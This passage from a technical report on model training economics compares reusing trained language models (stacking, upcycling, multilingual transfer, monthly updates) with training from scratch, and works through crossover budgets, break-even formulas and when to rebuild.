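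If the small model is already trained, a modest enlargement is safest. Mallik and colleagues found that widening gave the most reliable gains when it doubled the parameter count, mostly in cases where the larger model trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the width is a much larger increase because it roughly quadruples the parameter count.

Upcycling suits a developer who has a good dense model, has less compute for further training than the original training used, and wants more capacity without a matching rise in compute per token. The hardware still has to hold all the experts in memory. Upcycling also suits a team that needs a dense model now and may want a mixture-of-experts model later, because the dense model is useful on its own.

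The best way to produce a small model depends mainly on whether a strong parent model is available. If one is, width pruning usually gives better accuracy than depth pruning, though depth pruning gives a faster model. Training from scratch is normally the better choice for a developer who has no parent model and needs only one small model.

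## When training from scratch overtakes reuse

Any advantage from reusing weights tends to shrink as training continues, as it did in the pruning experiments by Xu and colleagues. The crossover budget is the amount of further training at which the advantage disappears. Starting from scratch is the better choice only if a developer plans to train for longer than that.

### A law for two stages of training

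*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* measures how the lead depends on the existing model's training. Liew and Kato made over 450 runs with language models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained first on D1 tokens of general web text, then on D2 more tokens. In the second stage, some models kept their size and moved to program code or mathematics, while others doubled or quadrupled in size, by stacking or widening, and continued on web text. Liew and Kato tuned the peak learning rate for each model size and ended every measured run with learning-rate decay, so the baselines should be reasonably strong.

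They found that more first-stage training lowers the loss at the start of the second stage but makes it fall more slowly from there. The formula that fitted best is

L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 × log D1) + E.

L is the final loss on held-out text of the kind used in the second stage, and E is the part of that loss that more training can't remove. The factor D1^(−α1) represents the head start from first-stage training, which grows with D1. D2^(−α2) is the usual gain from second-stage training. The interaction term, α3 × log D1 (a natural logarithm), weakens that gain as D1 grows. To cover several model sizes, the researchers add a term B × N^(−β), where N is the number of parameters.

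For stacking, the fitted values are A = 33.394, α1 = 0.087, α2 = 0.119, α3 = 0.003, B = 22.471, β = 0.173 and E = 0.041, with N counted before stacking. Because α3 is rounded, using exactly 0.003 gives a loss of 1.96 for a run that reached 2.19. The calculations below use 0.00327 instead, which reproduces the published losses of the largest stacked model to within 0.01.

The table applies the formula to a 0.5-billion-parameter model stacked to 1 billion.

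| First-stage tokens | Loss after 10 billion second-stage tokens | Further drop from 10 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.43 | 0.059 |
| 10 billion | 2.39 | 0.049 |
| 100 billion | 2.34 | 0.040 |
| 1 trillion | 2.30 | 0.031 |

The most heavily trained model benefits about half as much from the same 10 billion tokens as the least trained one. It still has the lowest loss, so the extra first-stage training hasn't hurt it at this point. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the longest first stage reported for this model was 74 billion tokens.

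To check that the interaction term was needed, the researchers fitted several formulas to all but one of the runs, predicted the result of the remaining run, and repeated this for every run. These are the typical errors, in thousandths, for a 0.1-billion-parameter model.

| Second stage | With interaction | Without interaction | Separate terms for D1 and D2, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
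| Code with 25% replay | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Widening | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| Stacking | 2.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 |

The interaction term makes a modest difference for code and a large one for stacking. A formula from *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), in which the benefit of pretraining levels off but never changes the rate of later learning, did no better on stacking than a formula without the interaction. The slowdown also appeared when the second stage started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decayed, so a low final learning rate can't fully explain it. Heavily trained models had larger gradients in the second stage, which may mean that they are in a steeper region where progress is harder. Weight size, a suspected cause of plasticity loss in small networks, showed no clear trend.

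### The crossover budget of a stacked model

To find a crossover budget, we also need the curve for training from scratch. For web text, the fitted curve is

L = 10.383 × D^(−0.092) + 10.085 × N^(−0.105) + 0.041,

where D is the number of training tokens. The table compares a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with one stacked from a half-size model that had already trained on 37 billion tokens.

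| Training at full size | Stacked | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 2.316 | 2.347 |
| 40 billion tokens | 2.274 | 2.275 |
| 80 billion tokens | 2.232 | 2.207 |

The curves cross at about 41 billion tokens, or 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but they run so close together that rounding in the published coefficients could put the crossing anywhere from about 20 to 75 billion tokens. The paper's measured losses also show the from-scratch run overtaking the stacked ones, so the evidence for a crossing doesn't come only from the formula.

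Training from scratch overtakes reuse later if the small model was trained on more tokens. The crossover comes at about 26 billion tokens if the small model was trained on 9 billion, and at about 49 billion if it was trained on 74 billion. An eightfold increase in first-stage training less than doubles the crossover budget.

These figures leave out the compute used to train the small model. Training it on 37 billion tokens took about as much compute as training the full-size model on 18 billion. If the developer stacks it and trains the stacked model on 10 billion tokens, the loss is 2.36. With the same total compute, a from-scratch run could process 28 billion tokens and reach 2.31. By these curves, a developer who has neither model shouldn't train the small one this long just to stack it. This fits the advice in *Stacking Your Transformers* to stack early.

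The shortcut formula for the crossover budget in an appendix to the paper is too unreliable to use. It gives about 100 trillion tokens for this model, over 2,000 times the figure above. Solving the equations with α3 set to exactly 0.003 gives values close to the shortcut's, so the rounding error probably affects the shortcut too. The shortcut's figure of 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model is suspect for the same reason.

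### Can a less trained model be the better start?

The two-stage law also implies a second kind of crossing, between models with different amounts of first-stage training. Their curves should meet where α3 × log D2 equals α1, which for stacking is at about 360 billion second-stage tokens. Past that point, the model with less first-stage training would give the better result.

Nobody has clearly observed training from scratch overtaking reuse. One study continued training stacked 1-billion-parameter models to 258 billion tokens. At 148 billion, the model with the longest first stage (74 billion tokens) had a loss 0.0083 lower than the model with the shortest (9 billion). At 258 billion, this lead had roughly halved to 0.0043, with a measurement error of 0.0012 to 0.0016. The study also trained a 15-million-parameter model, stacked to 30 million, on an extreme number of tokens for its size,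 but the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

The experiments show that the benefit of starting from a better-trained model fades, and that a run from scratch can overtake a run that starts from such a model. They don't show that a developer would be better off reusing an earlier, less trained checkpoint.

### The upcycling threshold

Liew and colleagues fitted the same law to mixture-of-experts models upcycled from dense ones. The interaction term again improved predictions, cutting the error from 0.0095 to 0.0031 for models with eight experts, two of them active per token, but it barely changed the error for models with four experts, two of them active.

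For the eight-expert design, they give a threshold

D* ≈ 4 × (N/10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 × log(N/10⁹)) billion tokens,

where N is the size of the dense model. This comes to 25 billion tokens for a dense model with 0.1 billion parameters, 4 billion for one with 1 billion, and 1.2 billion for one with 7 billion. On the face of it, upcycling a large model is hardly ever worthwhile.

But the formula assumes that the dense model's training, the upcycled model's training and the from-scratch run are all D* tokens long. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on only 4 billion tokens is a poor starting point, and few developers would have one. If the dense model trained on 74 billion tokens, the crossing calculated from the paper's coefficients is at about 37 billion. That figure is again very uncertain because the curves are almost parallel there, but D* is clearly not the point at which every upcycled model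 of that size loses its lead.

A similar problem affects the often-quoted finding by Komatsuzaki and colleagues that upcycling keeps its advantage up to "120% of the sunk cost". Liew and colleagues take this to mean that a from-scratch model would need 2.4 trillion tokens to match a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, upcycled, and then trained on 0.4 trillion more. Upcycling would then save 2 trillion tokens. On the previous section's reading, the from-scratch model catches up when its training and the upcycled model's additional training each amount to 120% of the dense model's original training, so a developer who trained for that long would save nothing.

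The second reading is safer to plan with. The eight-expert design takes 1.75 times as much compute per token as the dense model. On the first reading, upcycling would therefore take as much compute as 2.7 trillion dense tokens, including the dense model's own training, and training from scratch would take as much as 4.2 trillion. Upcycling would take over a third less compute even for a developer who started with nothing. In Liew and colleagues' own experiments, however, training from scratch was better at any compute budget if no dense model existed yet. The from-scratch model in *OLMoE* also caught up after less training than the dense model had received.

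### Starting from a multilingual model

The most direct measurement at a larger scale comes from *ATLAS*, a study of multilingual training by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025). They trained models on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages, then continued training each one on a single language. For comparison, they trained models of the same size from scratch on that language.

At 2 billion parameters, training from the multilingual model gave better results at first in all eight languages plotted, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers have no clear explanation for the differences between languages. English made up 5% of the multilingual training data and each of the other languages 1.4%, which complicates the comparison.

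Across model sizes, they fitted the compute at the crossing as

C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65 FLOP.

Dividing the compute by 6N puts the crossing at about 84 billion tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 131 billion for 1 billion and 206 billion for 2 billion. (A figure caption in the paper has a coefficient nine times as large, which must be a mistake because it would put the crossing for the 2-billion-parameter model at 1.9 trillion tokens.) Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a summary of *ATLAS* on Google's research site, call the formula a rule of thumb and note that the exact threshold depends on the starting model and its data mix.

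The comparison excludes the compute used to train the multilingual model, which was about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP at the 2-billion-parameter size. That is 3.5 to 7 times the compute at which training from scratch overtakes reuse, so a developer who wanted only one language would not train the multilingual model first. The test also measured performance only in the target language, so a developer who wants to preserve performance in the other languages would need replay.

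### Small models that never caught up

The idea that pretraining can hinder later learning predates these laws. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared language models trained on English text and then Python code with models trained on Python alone. Pretraining helped greatly when code was scarce. For a 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as adding about a thousand times that amount of Python. That multiplier falls by a factor of about 6.6 for every tenfold increase in code.

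Models with a million parameters did better trained from scratch than pretrained once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a model of their size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", as if pretraining had hardened the weights.

They also pointed out that their training settings came from earlier work on training from scratch, and that they had made only limited attempts to find better ones for fine-tuning. Careful tuning might therefore have eliminated the pretrained models' disadvantage. They thought large models might behave differently too.

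### Overtrained models and fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report a stronger effect, that more pretraining makes the final model worse. They took checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. Afterwards, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on science questions. Its performance had fallen to that of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

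All the checkpoints came from one run, so they also differed in how far the learning rate had decayed. To remove this difference, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning rate schedule. They then either fine-tuned the models or added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more damage it took from the same amount of noise or from fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

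A possible explanation comes from a simplified model in the paper, in which a network learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. Each new pattern lowers the loss but is one more thing that a later change to the weights can damage. When noise is added, learning a pattern of strength σ changes the final loss by at least (c − σ) × σ, where c grows with the amount of noise. If c is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 can still lower the loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06, so training long enough to learn the weak pattern makes the model worse after the change.

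Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage, but the model may learn less of the new task. When the researchers picked the best learning rate for the new task each time, very long pretraining eventually worsened the 30-million-parameter model's loss on general text in four of six tasks and on the new task itself in two.

The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because they were trained on too few tokens per parameter. It began in OLMo-1B at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion is only about 430 per parameter for the larger models. If the effect depends on this ratio, it would appear in a 7-billion-parameter model only after over 17 trillion tokens, but the study did not test this.

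### How far the results agree

The crossover budgets above look inconsistent until they are set beside the training of the existing model.

| Reuse | Existing model's training | Crossover budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking, 0.5 to 1 billion parameters | 9 billion tokens | About 26 billion |
| The same | 74 billion | About 49 billion |
| Upcycling a 1-billion-parameter model | 4 billion | About 4 billion |
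| The same | 74 billion | About 37 billion |
| One language from a 2-billion-parameter multilingual model | 1 trillion | 144–283 billion |

For stacking and upcycling, the two methods with two rows each, a better-trained starting model keeps its lead for longer, but the crossover budget grows more slowly than the number of first-stage tokens. The ratio of crossover budget to first-stage tokens falls from nearly three to two thirds for stacking, and from one to a half for upcycling. The multilingual result, at 14–28%, fits the same pattern, though it comes from a different kind of update. Most updates in this report that add recent facts or a specialised skill to a heavily trained open model use far fewer tokens than that, so reuse is very likely the right choice for them.

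As model size increases, the threshold falls for upcycling but rises for the multilingual models. The multilingual study used the same 1 trillion tokens for every starting model, whereas in the upcycling formula the first stage shrinks along with the threshold. The network also has to learn different things in the two updates. Developers therefore shouldn't apply a rule about size from one to the other.

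Springer and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the two-stage law. Under the law, heavy first-stage training helps when the second stage is short and could hurt only when it is very long, but in their experiments it hurt after a short fine-tuning run. The difference arises partly because they also tested what the model had forgotten, while the law describes only the loss on second-stage text. Forgetting can't fully explain it, because OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions, the skill it was being taught. Its first stage was also far longer for its size than those used to derive the law, so the law may not hold at that extreme. Both the law and the experiments indicate that long training makes a model less adaptable. Whether that outweighs the better starting point from long training depends on the case, and the evidence that it can comes only from small models.

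### Finding the crossover for a particular project

None of these numbers transfers reliably, so a developer with a large budget should measure the two curves directly. Suppose the developer plans to train for 500 billion tokens, and the existing model is free and the same size as the new one.

1. Run a short trial of each route on the same data, with a learning rate tuned for that route. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, one run can supply four points, from short decays ending at 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens. The held-out text should include old as well as new material if both matter.

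2. Fit a curve of the form L = E + A × D^(−α) to each route, with the same E for both. The last point is best left out at first, to see whether the curve predicts it.

3. Solve for the point where the curves are equal.

4. Compare that point with the planned budget.

Suppose the trials give these losses.

| Tokens | Update | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 2.380 | 2.540 |
| 10 billion | 2.305 | 2.401 |
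| 20 billion | 2.239 | 2.289 |
| 40 billion | 2.183 | 2.197 |

The update has the lower loss at every measured point, but the fitted curves predict that training from scratch overtakes it at a crossover budget of about 58 billion tokens. With D in billions of tokens, the curves are 1.80 + 0.80 × D^(−0.20) for the update and 1.80 + 1.20 × D^(−0.30) for the from-scratch run. They are equal when D^0.10 = 1.20/0.80 = 1.5, which gives D = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. At the planned 500 billion tokens, the predicted losses are 2.03 for the update and 1.99 from scratch, which favours starting again.

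The crossover point is very sensitive to the fit. It would be 41 billion tokens if the ratio were 1.45 instead of 1.5, and 80 billion if it were 1.55. This uncertainty doesn't affect the choice for a budget of 500 billion tokens. For a budget of 60 billion, either option could be better, but the two models would be almost equally good, so a wrong choice would make little difference.

If each decay takes a tenth of its run, each route's trial processes 43.5 billion tokens. The developer can continue the winning run from its constant phase, so the comparison wastes only that run's four decays (7.5 billion tokens) and the entire losing trial, a total of 51 billion tokens, or about 10% of the planned budget. For smaller projects, the trials have to be shorter or use smaller models, which makes the extrapolation less reliable.

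If one route uses more compute per token than the other, the developer should fit the curves to FLOP instead of tokens. The result also changes if the developer had to train the existing model first. If that model was the same size and took 100 billion tokens to train, the update's loss after 40 billion tokens (2.18) should be compared with the from-scratch loss after 140 billion (2.07), which is already lower.

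## Why the first model costs more, and how many updates repay it

If a team hasn't trained the first model yet, its cost is part of the decision. A team that plans to update a model, or to derive several others from it, often spends more on the first model than it would on a one-off. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how many later versions there will be.

### Where the extra cost comes from

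A model that has to serve several purposes needs broader training data than its first use requires. *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training* (Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports how this affects training time for networks that simulate particle detectors. Training one network on 10,000 detector designs took 852 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with 304 GPU-hours to train a network from scratch for a single detector.

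A parent model for pruning takes more compute to train because it is larger than the model pruned from it. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the parent took about 40% more compute than the 250-billion-token from-scratch run.

Training settings that keep a model adaptable can make the first release worse. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measures this for weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights at each training step by the learning rate times a chosen setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the common default setting of 0.1, each step shrinks them by 0.01%. The researchers pretrained language models with different settings, then fine-tuned them on various tasks. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results on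 reasoning tasks afterwards.

A developer who chooses 0.3 therefore gets a slightly worse first model for the same compute. This conflict doesn't always arise. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a setting of 1.0 was best both before and after fine-tuning. The penalty that Verwimp and colleagues used to speed up updates also made their from-scratch model more accurate.

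If the learning rate stays constant between releases, each release needs its own decay, which we calculated as 10% of the new tokens in the earlier example. Most of this extra training happens in the updates.

The case for using much of the training budget before the first release rests on argument rather than measurement. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used half of a 220-billion-token budget on the first of 114 monthly models, assuming that developers have plenty of data at the start and want a useful model early. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't show that half is the best share. Results from Öncel and colleagues suggest that a longer first run may even reduce what later updates gain, although their models also differed in data and design.

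Li and colleagues also assume, without measuring it, that storing old data costs little compared with training. A rough calculation supports this assumption. At four bytes per token, the 2.9 trillion tokens in their dataset would take about 12 terabytes. A copy of a 3-billion-parameter model with its optimizer state takes about 36 gigabytes, so 114 monthly copies would take about 4 terabytes.

### Two break-even formulas

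Let P be the cost of the first model in a reuse plan, S the cost of an ordinary from-scratch run, and F the cost of each update. The comparison is meaningful only if all versions are good enough for the same purpose.

Suppose the first model is itself a product, so the developer would have trained a first version anyway. With n updates, reuse costs P + nF. Training every version from scratch costs (n + 1)S, because there are n + 1 versions. Reuse is cheaper when

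n > (P − S)/(S − F).

The numerator is the extra cost of the first model, and the denominator is what each update saves.

If the first model is only a starting point and has no use of its own, the developer compares P + NF with NS for N derived models. Reuse is then cheaper when

N > P/(S − F).

Suppose S = 100, P = 250 and F = 40. If the first model is itself a product, the break-even number is 150/60 = 2.5, so reuse has the lower total from the third update onward (370 units against 400 for training from scratch). If it isn't, the break-even number is 250/60, or about 4.2, so reuse has the lower total from the fifth derived model onward (450 units against 500).

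Both results depend heavily on the saving per update. If replay and trial runs raised F from 40 to 70, the saving would halve and both break-even numbers would double. If F reached 100, updates would save nothing, so they could never offset the first model's extra cost.

From-scratch runs often become more expensive as data accumulate, in which case the developer can add up the savings from each update. If the next two from-scratch runs would cost 130 and 160 units and each update still costs 40, the updates save 90 and 120 units. The total of 210 exceeds the first model's extra cost of 150, so two updates repay it.

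Developers recover the extra cost of the first model only if they make enough of the planned updates. If a developer has probability q of making another update after each release, the average number of updates is q/(1 − q). A plan that breaks even at 2.5 updates needs q to be at least 71%.

*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) applies the second formula to a video-generation model that its developers adapt once and then train for several tasks. In one comparison, the two-stage route took 13,000 steps in total and direct training took 30,000. If each step takes the same compute in both stages, the two-stage route uses less compute even for a single task, but the developers did not measure how compute per step differs between the stages.

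### One pretrained network for several detectors

Buss and colleagues work out a full example of the second formula for calorimeters, detectors that measure a particle's energy from the shower of other particles it sets off. Physicists simulate these showers with Geant4, an accurate but slow program. Neural networks can produce similar showers much faster, but each new detector design normally needs its own network and a large set of simulated showers to train it.

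The researchers pretrained a network on 4 million showers from the 10,000 synthetic designs, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 showers from ALLEGRO, a proposed detector well outside the range of those designs. Pretraining took 852 GPU-hours and fine-tuning took 125 ± 10, while training from scratch on 100,000 ALLEGRO showers took 304 ± 44. Pretraining therefore breaks even at 852/(304 − 125) = 4.8 detectors, so it reduces total GPU-hours starting with the fifth.

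The error bars are standard deviations over five seeds. If we treat them as independent, the saving is 179 ± 45 GPU-hours per detector and the break-even number is between 3.8 and 6.4, that is, the fourth to the seventh detector. An average over five runs is more certain than any single run, so using standard errors instead narrows the range to 4.3–5.4.

The researchers also pretrained a network on only 2.5% of the showers, which took 45 GPU-hours. The break-even number for this network is 0.25 (0.20–0.34 with the error bars), which the paper rounds to 0.3. Pretraining would save more GPU time than it took with the first detector, but only if the resulting networks were equally good. The table gives the distance between the generated showers and Geant4's; a lower distance is better.

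| Training | ALLEGRO showers | GPU-hours per detector | Distance from Geant4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1,000 | – | 0.0845 ± 0.0010 |
| From scratch | 10,000 | – | 0.0112 ± 0.0039 |
| From scratch | 100,000 | 304 ± 44 | 0.0135 ± 0.0059 |
| Full pretraining | 1,000 | 125 ± 10 | 0.0162 ± 0.0020 |
| Small pretraining | 1,000 | 125 ± 10 | 0.0252 ± 0.0016 |

The fully pretrained network matches the 100,000-shower baseline within the spread between seeds. The network with less pretraining has a distance nearly twice the baseline's, so 0.25 is not a break-even number at equal quality.

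The baseline training run may be longer than necessary. Training from scratch on 10,000 showers worked at least as well as training on 100,000, but the paper doesn't report how many GPU-hours it took. If it took 200, the break-even number for full pretraining would be 852/75 = 11.4. If it took less than 125, pretraining would never save GPU-hours. The reported times are also hard to reconcile with the stated limit of 24 hours on four GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, for each of these runs.

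The training showers also have to be simulated, which took 683 CPU-hours for the full pretraining set. Each detector needs 63 CPU-hours of simulation for training from scratch and 0.6 for fine-tuning, so the break-even number for simulation alone is 10.9 detectors. Simulation hardly affects the total cost, because CPU-hours are cheap. If one GPU-hour costs as much as 20 CPU-hours, the combined break-even number is 4.9 detectors.

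The calculation assumes that every detector costs as much as ALLEGRO. A design inside the pretraining range may need no fine-tuning. Buss and colleagues write that pretraining is then repaid immediately, but with F = 0 and the same S, their formula gives 852/304 = 2.8 detectors. Even five detectors isn't many during development, when physicists may revise one design many times and need a new network for each revision.

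### Eleven years of monthly updates

TiC-LM tests a much longer series of updates. Li and colleagues grouped web pages from 114 crawls, made between May 2013 and July 2024, by the month of the crawl's release. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it on each later month in turn. Each of the 113 updates used about 1 billion tokens in a run totaling 220 billion, and about 2.9 billion in a run totaling 440 billion.

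For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of data. Each used as many tokens as the 220-billion-token run had processed by the same point, drawn equally from all the months of data available by then. The first used 110 billion tokens, the last used 220 billion, and the seven together used 1.16 trillion.

The best updates overall drew half of their tokens from the current month and half from earlier months, and lowered the peak learning rate over the series. The table shows the average loss minus the last retrained model's loss on the same text, so lower is better. "Current month" means text from the month of a model's latest update. For the retrained series, the researchers always used the most recent of the seven models.

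| Training | Total tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates with 50% replay | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
| Updates with 50% replay | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Seven retrained models | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The 440-billion-token run with replay nearly matches the retrained models on earlier months and does better on current and later ones. It used 2.6 times fewer tokens (1,160/440). Part of its advantage on current text comes from being more up to date, because a retrained model could be almost two years old by the time of testing.

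Updating saves compute only if the developer wants the intermediate models. Training the July 2024 model from scratch took 220 billion tokens, half the tokens and compute of the whole series of updates. That model also scored 50.6 on a set of 22 general tests, compared with 49.3 for the final updated model.

Any two of the retrained models together took less compute than the 440-billion-token updating run, but the last one and any two others took more. Updating therefore takes less compute when a developer needs the last model and at least two of the earlier ones. Retraining a new model for each of the 114 months would take about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as updating.

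The updated run needed twice as many tokens as the last retrained model to come close to it. With 220 billion tokens, it was clearly worse on earlier months. The longer run with replay did better than the retrained series on Wikipedia facts that had changed, but worse on programming questions and on the documentation for NumPy, a long-established mathematics library. Replay improved results on NumPy but worsened them on PyTorch, a newer library, because it gave more weight to pages written before PyTorch existed.

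Small, frequent updates also seem to need a lower learning rate. Without replay, the best fixed peak rate for the monthly updates was a thirtieth of the first run's peak. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose updates were about as long as the original training, got the best results on new text by returning to the old peak. The token counts leave out the extra memory and running time for the penalties against forgetting that Li and colleagues also tested.

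### How long to train the shared model

The break-even formulas treat P and F as fixed, but a developer can choose how to divide compute between them. More shared training raises P and may reduce the further training each derived model needs.

Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, looked for the best way to divide training between a shared model and specialized copies of it. They sorted web text into 16 groups by meaning, trained one model on all of it, made 16 copies, and continued training each copy on one group. If the shared model trains on D tokens and each copy trains on D′ more, the total is D + 16 × D′ tokens.

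An extra 16 billion tokens could all go to shared training or be divided among the 16 specialists, at 1 billion each. The best time to split the shared model into specialists is when both options would lower the average loss by the same amount. The researchers found this point by fitting their own scaling law for two-stage training.

For a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a budget of 720 billion tokens, the best point to split into 16 specialists was after 340 billion tokens of shared training, or 47% of the budget. That left about 24 billion tokens for each specialist. Training 16 separate models on as many tokens as each specialist saw across both stages would have taken 5.8 trillion tokens, eight times the budget. For a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the same total compute, the best point was after 220 billion tokens, about 63% of its token budget. As the budget grows, the best amount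 of shared training rises, but its fraction of the total falls.

At both sizes, the specialists' average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 1.5–2% higher than that of a single model trained with the whole budget. Splitting too early can hurt performance. In tests with total budgets of 120 to 360 billion tokens, specialists with no shared training did much worse than a single model. The exception was a 125-million-parameter model trained for a very long time relative to its size, which did best with no shared training.

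These results suggest that developers who know they will need many specialist models should stop the general training run earlier than they would for a general-purpose product. The comparison leaves out the cost of storing 16 models and choosing among them for each request.

### Putting specialist data into the first run

A developer who knows what a model will later specialise in can mix some of that specialist data into the first training run. Experiments in 2026 tested this on one-billion-parameter language models, using 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. The models were pretrained on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of them from the specialist dataset, and then fine-tuned on the same dataset. At 5%, a model saw the dataset about 33 times during pretraining.

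Early mixing reduced the pretraining needed to reach a given loss after fine-tuning. Without it, reaching the same loss took 1.40 times as many pretraining tokens for chemistry, 1.56 times as many for proofs and 1.75 times as many for music. Early mixing kept the total number of tokens the same and barely changed the loss on general text. Adding replay during fine-tuning didn't provide the same benefit.

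But too much repetition does harm. The best share for the music data was 10% in runs of under 30 billion tokens and 2% in runs of more than about 240 billion. With a dataset of just 3 million tokens, even a share of 0.1% led to overfitting in long runs.

Early mixing matters most when the general data contains little of the specialist material. This is compatible with the advice to train a general model first and specialise later, because the 16 groups in the study by Seto and colleagues all came from the text used in the shared stage. Every specialist had therefore already been trained on data of its own kind.

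Early mixing also requires the developer to train its own first model. A developer who would otherwise download one needs another way to recover that cost, such as using a smaller model. On mathematical proofs, a one-billion-parameter model with early mixing outperformed a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model. Early mixing closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes on music, but only 23% on chemistry.

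A published estimate puts the break-even point at about 1 trillion tokens processed in use. The figure is lower if we count only FLOP. Pretraining takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the smaller model saves about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so the savings equal the pretraining compute after about 300 billion tokens. A small internal tool would process far fewer tokens than either figure.

*Osprey* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining compute can be recovered only through savings during use. Osprey is a small network that predicts the next few tokens so that a larger language model can check them together, which speeds up generation. Pretraining it takes 576 hours on an H100 processor for a short run or 3,040 for a long one, but doesn't reduce the training needed to adapt it to each larger model. S − F is therefore zero, and no number of adaptations would offset the pretraining. With one large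 model, Osprey generated text 17.5% faster than an existing method, saving about 880 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At that rate, generating about 3.5 billion tokens would save as many GPU-hours as the long run used. The short run would need 0.65 billion if it gave the same speed-up.

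## Deciding when to stop updating and rebuild

The break-even formulas hold the training cost and quality of each update constant. Both usually change over a long series of updates, so after each release the developer has to decide again whether to keep the current model, update it or rebuild it from scratch. The choice also affects later versions, because each update inherits the weights and design of the previous version.

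### What builds up over a series

Forgetting can accumulate over repeated updates. In *A First Look at Class Incremental Learning in Deep Learning Mobile Traffic Classification*, Bovenzi, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to recognise which Android app had produced a stretch of network traffic, then added two apps at a time. They measured F1, a score that falls when the classifier misses an app's traffic or attributes other traffic to it. After one update, F1 on the old apps was about 10 points lower on average than for a network trained from scratch. The drop on old apps grew in proportion to the number of updates, over up to four updates. Adding ten apps in one update did less damage than adding them in five updates of two.

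The small store of old examples is probably part of the cause. The network could replay only 1,000 of them, so each app's share fell from 100 with 10 apps to about 55 with 18. Bovenzi and colleagues recommend retraining from scratch after a few updates. An update took 2.23 minutes and full training took 23.04, so four updates and one rebuild would still take only 32 minutes, compared with 115 for five rebuilds.

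Storing more old data reduces forgetting, but updates take more compute as the archive grows. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* measures both effects in a compressed memory of patient records that a language model can consult. The memory started with one record and gained another in each of 13 updates. It is a trained cache rather than a set of model weights, but each update continues training from the previous version, as a model update does.

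| Old training data replayed | Accuracy after 13 updates | Cost of the last update, relative to training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | About 1/15 |
| Half | 51.8% | About 1/2 |
| All | 52.5% | 1.06 |
| Trained from scratch | 46.4% | 1 |
| Never updated | 35.0% | 0 |

Without replay, 13 updates achieved almost nothing. The series with and without replay were indistinguishable through the fourth update, so the damage appeared late. The series with replay appeared to outperform training from scratch, but this could be chance because the experiment used one seed and 280 questions.

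If each new record counts as one unit of data, update number g trains on 1 + g/2 units when it replays half of the old data. The first update uses 1.5 units and the thirteenth 7.5, for a total of 58.5, compared with 104 for training from scratch every time. A developer can avoid this growth by making replay a fixed share of each update, as in TiC-LM, where replay was half of every monthly update, but each old example is then replayed less and less often.

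Loss of plasticity is harder to predict. After many updates, it left the networks that Dohare and colleagues tested performing worse than networks retrained from scratch. Verwimp and colleagues avoided it over ten updates by including measures against it.

A model's design also becomes outdated. A tokenizer chosen years earlier may split new kinds of text into too many pieces. If it needs 20% more tokens than a current one for the same text, training and use both cost about 20% more at the same model size. A developer can convert the model to a new vocabulary without rebuilding it, as Einarsson did, but the conversion and the retraining that follows add to the cost of updating. Old mistakes can also remain in the weights, as OpenAI found with a model it updated for ten months.

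### OpenAI Five and Rerun

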